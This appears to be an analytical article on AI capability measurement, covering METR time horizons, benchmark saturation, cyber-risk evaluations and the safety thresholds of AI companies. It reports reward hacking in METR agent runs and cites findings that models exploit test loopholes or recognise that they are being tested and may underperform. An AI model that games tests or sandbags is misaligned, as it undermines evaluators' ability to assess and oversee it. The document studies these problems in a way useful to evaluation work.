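The new tasks changed the estimates for older models as well as recent ones. METR (2026) reports that the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The doubling time since 2024 shortened from 109 days to 89, which means 17-fold growth in a year instead of 10-fold. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

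The larger suite reached its limit after a little over three months. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that it couldn't reliably measure anything longer. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, so the top of the curve was mostly extrapolated from shorter tasks. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each of the five would pass all or none of them about 6% of the time.

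*How to game the METR plot* had already raised the same problem at an earlier stage of the chart, when only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered and one or two extra passes could raise a horizon significantly. Most of those 14 were security puzzles and machine-learning tasks, which AI companies train their models on for commercial reasons anyway.

When so few tasks decide the result, it can also depend on how cheating is scored. METR flags runs that may involve reward hacking, and human reviewers then decide how to score them. In June, METR calculated three values for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted cheating, and didn't consider them robust. Suppose an agent passes two of the five longest tasks honestly, fails one and cheats on two. Its pass rate on them is 80% if cheating counts as a pass, 40% if it counts as a failure and 67% if those runs are left out. Counting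 cheating as a failure may be too harsh, because the agent might have solved the task honestly if it hadn't found the shortcut.

### The November update

METR extended the scale again on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new evidence on public models. METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

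*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Those results concern work that a program can check. Models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. In another test, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. A horizon in hours doesn't apply to such work, because it assumes that someone can tell when the task is finished.

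Human completion times are also less reliable for longer tasks. Paying several people to spend weeks on the same job is expensive, so METR has to estimate more of the times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how much this kind of uncertainty matters. METR's analysis treats each human time as exactly known, although it may be based on a few attempts, or on a rough estimate where nobody succeeded. The analysis also ignores failed attempts.

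Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If METR overstated every human time by 50%, every horizon would be 50% too long, but the growth from one model to the next would be the same. The doubling time would be wrong only if the error differed between short and long tasks. That could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish them faster and make them look shorter. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

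The same increase in time horizon is also harder to achieve at some points on the scale than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

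### Benchmark hours and working hours

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's coding agents finish real research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rises from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rises from 13% to 35%.

METR's curve can turn these into approximate horizons. If the two groups of tasks take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints, the 50% horizon was about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The 80% horizon went from 13 minutes to just 16. The curve became shallower, so agents gained a lot on long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones. (The 80% figures are shaky, since they lie far below the shortest tasks in the data.)

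In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes for Google. He estimates that extrapolating METR's chart to current models gives an 80% horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's. He thinks such charts badly mislead people about what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is widening.

The size of the gap is convincing evidence that a benchmark hour is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's work. METR similarly notes that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work and that its contractors lack an employee's background knowledge, so a two-hour task might take an insider far less time.

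The claim about growth is weaker because it depends on the 80% level. By the calculation above, OpenAI's 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from METR's rate. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports OpenAI's warning that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. If staff assigned harder tasks each month, the success rate could stay constant even as the agents got better.

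### Joining benchmarks through shared models

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on many existing benchmarks instead of one suite. It fits a logistic model to scores on whole benchmarks, estimating a capability for each AI model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. These estimates are the values that best reproduce all the known scores. An AI model can be included even if it hasn't taken every benchmark.

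Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark, model B scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one, and model C scores 50% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, B is two units above A and C is two units above B, so C is four units above A even though A and C have no benchmark in common.

B links the two tests reliably only if it has a middling score on both. If B's true score on a benchmark is 50%, an error of one percentage point shifts its estimated capability by 0.04 units. If its true score is 99%, recording 98% shifts the estimate by 0.7 units. Saturated benchmarks and top tiers where scores are at zero are therefore poor links, and a new benchmark contributes little until some models pass part of it.

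Epoch AI gave GPT-5 an index score of 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. It estimates the trend at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI, using its own version of the index, estimates 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The two estimates cover different periods and don't by themselves show that progress has sped up.

Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points, every 3.7 months. METR's own estimates of 3.6 to 4 months are close, which suggests that the rule still held reasonably well after METR added longer tasks. However, the rule only predicts horizons for the kind of tasks METR uses.

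An index of public models can also miss progress in models that companies haven't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recounts that METR studied Anthropic's internal models and concluded that their capabilities had improved about twice as fast (interval about 1.3 to 3 times) since October 2025 as in the year and a half before that. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up with its competitors.

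Errors in the benchmark scores carry over into the index. Scores will understate capability if a sixth of a benchmark's tasks reject correct work, and memorized answers will inflate them. Using a single number also means assuming that abilities improve more or less together. A model that got much better at mathematics and no better at law would move up the scale just like one that improved a little at both. Finally, the index can show with some confidence that one model is ahead of another, but a ten-point gain represents the same amount of progress at every level only if the logistic model is right.

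### Credit above the pass mark

How hard a benchmark looks depends partly on its pass mark. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, 54% of all runs pass if the mark is 75% of the available credit, 32% pass at 85%, and 7% pass at 95%. At the highest mark, two combinations of harness and model have no passing runs. The rankings at 85% and 95% are fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.87, so the strictest mark makes the benchmark look much harder but adds little information about which agent is better.

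Dong and colleagues, whose experiment with several pass marks showed how one mark limits the range of ability that a test can distinguish, propose a continuous score for tasks that produce a measurable quantity. If J is the result, J_base a simple baseline and J_ref a strong human result, the score is

log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base).

The score can't go below 0 or above 3, and an invalid result gets 0. If an expert makes a slow database query four times as fast, an agent that makes it twice as fast scores 0.5, one that matches the expert scores 1, and one that makes it 16 times as fast scores 2. The logarithm gives every doubling the same credit whatever the unit, and the upper limit stops one extraordinary result from dominating the average.

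Allowing scores above 1, the mark for matching the reference, relieves saturation. On ALE-Bench, the set of programming contests, nearly half of all runs beat the median human. Partial credit that stopped at the human level left the ten best models tied, while a score that could go higher separated them into three groups. On a tier where agents almost never match the reference, the useful credit is for results below that level, and extending the scale upwards changes nothing for now.

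Dong and colleagues also reran 13 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench whose tests measure a quantity but report only whether it meets a threshold. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on the number of passes. On a task about speeding up a portfolio calculation, all their runs passed, but the median speedup was 10.9-fold for Opus 5 and 1.3-fold for the other two. With three attempts per task, these results are better evidence about individual tasks than about which model is best overall.

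But much agentic work has no such quantity. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks have one, and Dong and colleagues found none in a sample of 30 from SWE-bench Verified, where a bug fix is either correct or not. Faulty tests are the bigger problem there. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing fixes, while adjacent agents at the top of the leaderboard are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

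An improvement that takes less work is to link an old version of a benchmark to its successor. Dong and colleagues split ALE-Bench into an older half and a harder, newer one. Rerunning only three reference agents linked the halves almost as accurately (within 1 to 3 points) as rerunning every old model. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have already been run on both versions of *Agents' Last Exam*, so running a third agent might be enough to link them roughly.

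METR has tried a graded measure called the expenditure horizon, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. It is the budget, in dollars, at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. METR estimates that people spend about $2,500 on each further 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. If the test had instead required a 5% gain to pass, for example, all six models would have scored zero.

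### Improvement during a run

Another option is to track how a score rises while the agent works. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's research group Seed, has 134 tasks in fields from software engineering to formal mathematics. Recorded expert effort averages 57 hours per task, and agents get at least 12 hours. They can test their work locally and submit it to a separate grader, which returns feedback while they keep working.

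*EdgeBench* fits the average score after t hours with

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β).

S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, t_mid is the time the agent takes to reach half of it, and β sets how abruptly the score rises. This is METR's logistic curve reversed, with the agent's own working time on the horizontal axis. If S_max is 60, t_mid is 2 hours and β is 1, the agent scores 30 after 2 hours, 45 after 6 and about 51 after 12, and another 60 hours would add only about 7 points.

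The curve fits the averages of five models with an R² of at least 0.997. Fitted to the first 6.5 hours, it predicts the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point. This accuracy is partly to be expected, because the score is the best so far, which can't fall, and an average over 134 tasks is bound to be smooth. The forecast also covers less than one doubling of the running time. Other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with errors of 0.40 points against 0.39. Individual tasks show long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and relapses, so the formula can't predict when an agent will solve a particular hard task.

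The parameters can still separate problems that look alike in a single score. More time won't help an agent with a low S_max. An agent with a high S_max and a long t_mid is slow, so it would look almost as bad in a one-hour test. *EdgeBench* also reports that agents' learning speed has roughly doubled every three months among models released since September 2025. That pace is similar to METR's, though the two measurements are very different.

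### How long hard tiers lasted

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the ARC-AGI-3 games, in March 2025, the leading systems had single-digit scores. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The human baseline is 100% because at least two members of the public had solved each puzzle before the launch, but the average participant scored 60%. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026.

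The table compares early and later best scores on hard benchmarks and tiers.

| Benchmark or tier | Early best score | Later best score | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 1.96% (October 2023) | 80.9% on the Verified subset (February 2026) | 28 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Below 10% (March 2025) | 84.6% (February 2026) | 11 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% on the corrected set (September 2026) | 14 |
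| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on harness (September 2026) | 5 |
| *Agents' Last Exam*, hardest tier | 2.6% (mid-2026) | 15.8% (November 2026) | About 5 |
| GDPx | 12.0% (2 November 2026) | 19.3% (26 November 2026) | Under 1 |

Lifetimes of one to two years roughly match the item model's prediction. A task gives at least a quarter of its maximum information while the agent's chance of passing is between 7% and 93%. On METR's curve with a k of 1, the agent's time horizon has to double about 5.3 times for its chance of passing to cross that range. At one doubling every four months, this takes 21 months. Makers can keep a benchmark useful for longer by mixing easy and hard tasks, but then fewer tasks are informative at any one time.

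The table is weak evidence that hard tiers now fall faster than they used to. Four of its six rows end with high scores, and nobody knows how long the other two benchmarks will last. An average over the four that fell would leave out the most durable benchmarks and so understate how long hard tiers last. ARC-AGI-3's record also partly reflects a harness that had been discarding the models' reasoning.

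### Could anyone have forecast the rise?

METR's trend yielded at least one good prediction. In January METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes. GPT-6 Astra came out a little over nine months after that model, so the 89-day doubling time implies a horizon of about 48 hours, and the older figure of 109 days implies 32. (In March METR corrected an error that had inflated recent values by up to a fifth, which would lower both.) The working week that Faisal reports is within that range, although METR measured the trend on different tasks. The fast scenario in *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast, was less accurate. Naam notes that in that scenario agents would by now be completing tasks that take people months.

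Forecasting the score on a particular tier is harder. Scores on Tier 4 of FrontierMath rose from 5% to 48% in its first ten months. In the item model, the log-odds of passing rise in a straight line when ability grows steadily. Extending that line by four months gives 74%, but the actual score was 97.6%. The forecast was too low partly because some problems were broken. If all 19 problems that Epoch AI later corrected or removed had been impossible to pass, scores on the sound problems had risen from 8% to 77%. Extending a straight line from those adjusted scores gives 94%. Nobody outside Epoch could have made this adjustment in May, because Epoch announced the corrections in June.

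Near zero, the pass rate is practically useless for tracking progress. On the hardest tier of *Agents' Last Exam*, the best agent went from one pass to six in about five months. A straight line through the two results reaches 50% about four months after the second. But the confidence interval for the first result, one pass in 38, runs from 0.07% to 13.8%. Depending on where in that interval the line starts, it reaches 50% anywhere from six weeks to more than four years after the second result, even if the second score is treated as exact.

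Partial credit narrows this down. Codex's mean score on that tier rose from 11.2 with GPT-5.5 to 19.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and its pass rate rose from zero to 5.3%, or about 0.65 percentage points for each extra point of mean score. Applied to later agents, that ratio predicts a pass rate of 10.5% for GPT-6 Astra, which got 10.5%, 14.7% for Claude Opus 5.5, which got 15.8%, and 10.0% for GPT-6 Sol, which got 13.2%. None of these predictions is off by much more than one task.

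Some of this agreement is automatic, because every pass adds 2.6 points to the mean score. But the agents also did better on the tasks they failed. Assuming each pass earned full marks, the average score on failed tasks rose from 11.2 for GPT-5.5 to 14.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 18.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 21.5 for Opus 5.5. Anyone following the mean scores across two generations of models could have seen that pass rates would soon rise above zero. The first generation's scores alone would not have been enough, because the 11.2 points could equally have come from easy preliminary steps.

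## How do failures on hard tasks enter safety decisions?

AI companies also use test results to decide whether a new model is safe to release. They commonly argue that it is safe because it fails at tasks it would have to do to cause serious harm. Such a failure is strong evidence if the task is an easy step that the harm requires, but weak evidence if the task is very hard, because a dangerous model might fail it too. By the autumn of 2026, the leading models passed most of the easier tests, and OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that a model had reached one of the company's own danger thresholds.

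### From a failed task to a safe model

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out this reasoning for cyberattacks. They call it an inability argument, which claims that a model can't do something harmful even without safeguards. The developer first describes how the model might contribute to an attack, for example by helping someone with no technical skills find flaws in critical infrastructure software. The developer then chooses gradable tests of the same skills and measures how well novices and apprentice security workers do on them. The model is below the threshold if it can't raise a novice to the apprentice's level. Goemans and colleagues recommend starting with the attacks that take the least skill, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

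The conclusion follows only if the harm requires the tested skill, the testers got the model's best performance, and the result still holds when people use the model.

A model that fails a task may still be dangerous if a person can supply the skill it lacks. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against industrial equipment. The model didn't finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came before the equipment, so the failure showed little about how well it could attack the equipment itself. An attacker who could already get through the network might still have found the model useful.

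Good elicitation is harder to guarantee in a benchmark that also tracks progress. AISI gives models only 2.5 million tokens for each of its shorter cyber tasks so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this limit understates what they can do. It allows 100 million tokens in its longer attack simulations, and scores were still rising at that limit. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets a much stricter standard, requiring that the model still fail after additional training on the test tasks, for example on human demonstrations.

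How long a safety decision can rely on a model's failure at a hard task depends on how fast models improve. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated doubling time for the length of cyber tasks models can complete fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. If a harmful attack required tasks four times as long as a model can complete, that length would have to double twice. Developers would then have 16 months before a model could carry out the attack by the first estimate, and about nine by the second.

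If each of the three conditions independently has a 90% chance of being true, there is about a 73% chance that all three are. If one is false, the model may still be harmless, but the test doesn't show that it is. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers could assign such a probability to each claim and set thresholds conservatively to allow for imperfect elicitation.

### Easy steps and hard tasks

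Suppose that before any testing, a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. The table uses invented pass rates to show how one test result would change that estimate, for an easy step that the attack requires and for a very hard task that covers the whole attack.

| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
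| Easy necessary step | 98% | 60% | 1% | 29% |
| Very hard whole task | 20% | 1% | 17% | 83% |

Failing the easy step nearly rules out that a model is dangerous, because almost every dangerous model would pass it. But four out of five dangerous models would fail the hard task, so failing it barely changes the estimated probability that a model is dangerous.

Failures on many hard tasks can give stronger evidence that a model is not dangerous. If the model fails ten such tasks and the results are independent, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 3%. But hard tasks often share an obstacle or a faulty grader, and then ten failures may be little better evidence than one. The evidence is weaker still if someone chose the tasks because current models fail them. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could push developers to choose safety tests this way.

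Easy tiers are therefore better for ruling out danger, as long as they consist of steps that the harm requires. A pass on the hardest tier is strong evidence of danger if the tasks resemble the harm, but by then the model is already dangerous. An early warning has to come from tasks that models pass somewhat before they become dangerous, or from partial credit on hard tasks.

### A network attack in 32 steps

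AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete its 32-step simulation of an attack on a company's network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps over ten attempts and never finished. In April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10. It also completed the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had failed to do.

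Before April, a pass/fail record would have shown only zeros for Opus 4.6 and every earlier model. Those zeros would have offered little reassurance, because a model with a 10% chance of finishing on each attempt still fails ten in a row 35% of the time, and a 10% chance is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Even the difference between zero successes in ten attempts and three in ten could be due to chance (p = 0.21).

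The step counts gave more warning, but they were also ambiguous. Suppose a model has the same chance of success at every step and an attempt ends at the first failure. To average 16 steps, it needs a success rate of about 95% per step, which gives it a 21% chance of completing all 32. A model that always completes the first 16 steps but cannot do the seventeenth also averages 16, yet it never finishes. Testers can tell these cases apart by looking at where the attempts end, because the end points are spread out in the first case and all fall at the same step in the second.

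Mythos Preview's three complete attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. Its other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, hardly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. Most of the improvement came from the complete attempts, which suggests that there is an obstacle near the middle of the attack that the new model sometimes got past. If so, Opus 4.6's average showed that models had covered much of the attack, but not how soon one would complete it.

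The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them, but that the test can't show whether it could attack well-defended ones. Consistent failure would have been more informative, since a model that can't take over an undefended network is unlikely to take over a defended one. The test stopped providing that evidence about the leading models when they began to pass it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders, and AISI is building such tests. Failures on the new tests will be reassuring only if models that could carry out real attacks usually pass them.

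### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model at the Critical level also requires safeguards during development, so OpenAI needs warning of that level well before release.

OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" this level for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could no longer make a convincing inability argument, as it had for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it rated High rather than Critical,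 but it did not claim that Astra had the capability. It still acted on the preliminary results, pausing internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent ones, where it did much better than Sol. The Critical definition concerns unknown flaws, so the perfect score mainly showed that ExploitBench could no longer be used to rule out that level of capability. More direct evidence came from expert-led assessments, in which Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

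The case for releasing Astra then rested on safeguards rather than a lack of capability. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring and restricted access. Safeguards use resources even when the alarm turns out to be false. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% and reports that OpenAI is revising the framework.

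Similar results can lead companies to different decisions. Mythos Preview finished AISI's network simulation in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and GPT-5.5 later did the same. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that skeptics cited GPT-5.5's equal scores on a range of cyber benchmarks as a sign that Anthropic was exaggerating. The same scores could just as well mean that people worried too little about GPT-5.5.

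### When does AI double the pace of research?

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's thresholds as the point at which AI-assisted research makes AI capabilities improve twice as fast.

By February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, task-based tests had already become less useful for ruling out dangerous research abilities. On one test, the model achieved a 427-fold speedup in an experimental harness, above the 100-fold threshold. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a forum post, argues that Anthropic then judged the model's autonomy mainly from a survey of 16 people at the company and from general impressions. Anthropic's risk report that month rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research very low. METR, which had access to some unpublished material, found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk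 Report* that the report didn't adequately support that conclusion. By August, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk low, but with less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated.

Failing at research tasks is poor evidence about this threshold because a model can speed up research without doing it alone. In July Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for" its researchers and engineers. Yet METR found that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025. Human researchers were still in charge, and much of the gain came from using AI as an assistant. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions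 to model training by itself. Agents can therefore keep failing at the open-ended research that ASI-Bench aims to test while the pace of research nearly doubles.

Measuring the pace directly is difficult too. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR used benchmark scores to estimate the pace at 1.9 times its earlier level. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, so it's unclear whether the pace has doubled. METR also attributes most of the acceleration to AI, but not necessarily all of it. If AI accounts for two thirds of the extra 0.9, it alone would have raised the pace to only 1.6 times its earlier level. Staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Either they greatly overestimated the gain or most of it didn't lead to faster progress, so a staff survey is a poor way to measure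 progress.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met the doubling threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before,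 Anthropic said that this model probably didn't meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the declaration is about where the company's research is heading.

Anthropic's use of a forecast makes sense for an early warning. A change in the rate of progress becomes clear only after months of data, so a company that waited for a precise measurement would react late. But when a threshold depends on a company's expectations, the company can more easily declare it met or unmet as it sees fit, especially when the evidence is secret.

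### Testing before the evidence is clear

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive data. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees from over 30 countries.

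Bengio and colleagues also find that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often exploit loopholes in tests or recognise that they are being tested, in which case they might underperform. A model's failure on a test therefore doesn't by itself show that it lacks a dangerous ability. In 2025, several companies added safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons.

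Giving outside evaluators more access can make their results easier to trust. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about the model, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside.

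РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed common industry-wide rules. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, starting with proof that they can monitor a model's behaviour well enough. To measure capability, OpenAI suggests combining perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, with other tests.

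Perplexity would avoid the floor effect, but it doesn't correspond to any particular harm. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how well they can attack a network, for example if one had much more training on security tasks. Regulators would still need tests of specific dangerous skills to decide what safeguards each threshold should require.

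## Would passing the hardest tier show superintelligence?

Developers treat a model's failures as evidence that it lacks dangerous abilities. The names of some hard benchmarks invite the opposite inference, that an agent able to pass the hardest tasks would be superintelligent. The best agent has passed only six of the 38 tasks in the hardest tier of *Agents' Last Exam*, but other hard tiers have gone from near zero to near the maximum in about a year. The inference needs four things to be true:

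1. The tasks are a fair sample of a broad ability, such as professional work or research.
2. An agent can't pass them without that ability.
3. Passing takes more of the ability than the best humans have.
4. The agent can also use the ability outside the test.

The comparison with the best humans is the weakest part of the argument, because people supplied the answers to most of the tasks.

### What the makers claim

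Few benchmark makers defend the whole argument that passing the hardest tier would show superintelligence. Berkeley RDI interprets a passing score on *Agents' Last Exam* as showing that the agent can do the job, but an agent can be professionally competent without being better than the experts who supplied the tasks. ASI-Bench does put superintelligence in its title and treats a high score without guidance as evidence of autonomous research, although its makers already have a result for every project. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to call GPT-6 Astra artificial general intelligence (AGI) after its near-perfect score.

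According to its creators, high accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, the 2025 set of academic questions, would show expert-level performance on closed questions but wouldn't by itself suggest AGI or an ability to do research autonomously (quoted in Riemer and Peter, 2026, *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*).

### Thirty-eight tasks for 55 subfields

The hardest tier of *Agents' Last Exam* has 38 tasks, but the benchmark has 55 subfields. If each task belongs to one subfield, the tier covers at most 38 subfields, with one task in each. Passing one task in law or medicine is weak evidence of competence in the whole field.

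The tasks are also more neatly defined than most jobs. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that benchmark tasks are usually self-contained and easy to verify. In a workplace, one task often depends on others, goals can change during a project, and people may disagree about whether the result is good. It may not even be clear what needs doing, and an agent could pass all 38 tasks without having to decide that.

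Still, an agent that passed them all would be superhuman in its range, even if a specialist could match it on each task. A person who can simulate the filling of a plastic mould probably can't also judge chest X-rays and transcribe an orchestra. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mainly at Google DeepMind, accepts that expert-level performance across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but it reserves the word for something much stronger.

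### Passing without the ability

Riemer and Peter, of the University of Sydney, give three reasons for rejecting the idea that benchmarks like Humanity's Last Exam chart a path to AGI or superintelligence. When they wrote in January 2026, the best score on that exam had risen from 8% to 38.3% in about a year.

One objection is that an exam designed for people measures something else in a machine. A student who passes the bar exam has probably learned what a lawyer needs to know, but a language model that passes has produced correct-looking answers, which doesn't show that it can advise a nervous client or exercise judgement in an ambiguous case. Benchmarks built from finished projects partly answer this objection, since each task is a piece of the job. But they leave out advising the client, because no program can grade that conversation.

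Riemer and Peter also argue that human and machine intelligence are fundamentally different, because people have needs and goals and learn continuously from experience, while language models get their abilities from patterns in text and "don't really learn". This is less convincing as an objection to superintelligence, because a machine can surpass people without resembling them, as calculators do at arithmetic. The claim about learning is also outdated. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games while playing them, although it depended on notes and stored reasoning to keep what it had learned.

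Their remaining reason is that developers optimise models for leaderboards, so a rising score shows only that models have got better at the kind of question in the exam. This is a serious problem for any benchmark with a public format, including ARC-AGI-3. It is less serious for open mathematical problems, because developers can train a model on mathematics in general but not on solutions that nobody has found.

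If Riemer and Peter are right on all three points, a high score is poor evidence of superintelligence. But a high score wouldn't be evidence against superintelligence either, so the three points don't support their conclusion that any discussion of it "remains science fiction".

### The human ceiling

Suppose an expert has a 99% chance of passing each of 38 tasks, and a far better system has a 99.99% chance. The expert gets a perfect score 68% of the time and the system 99.6%, so they tie at 100% in most comparisons. With 500 tasks, the expert would fail about five and the system probably none, but a handful of faulty graders could hide that difference.

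An agent can also lose marks for being better than the expert who wrote the reference answer. If the reference answer for one of the nine chest X-rays in *Agents' Last Exam* is wrong, an agent that reads that X-ray correctly loses the mark.

Time and cost provide some information that the score leaves out. In *Agents' Last Exam*, an agent that finished an expert's 40-hour project within the five-hour limit would be at least eight times as fast as the expert. That speed is valuable, but an agent whose only advantage is speed might never produce work that the expert couldn't have produced with more time.

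Genewein and colleagues define a superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of experts, not just a single expert, on virtually all tasks. As a minimum, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The restriction to 2010 technology prevents the experts from building a superintelligence to do the work. They use "AGI" for a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, which is a lower standard than ARC Prize's.

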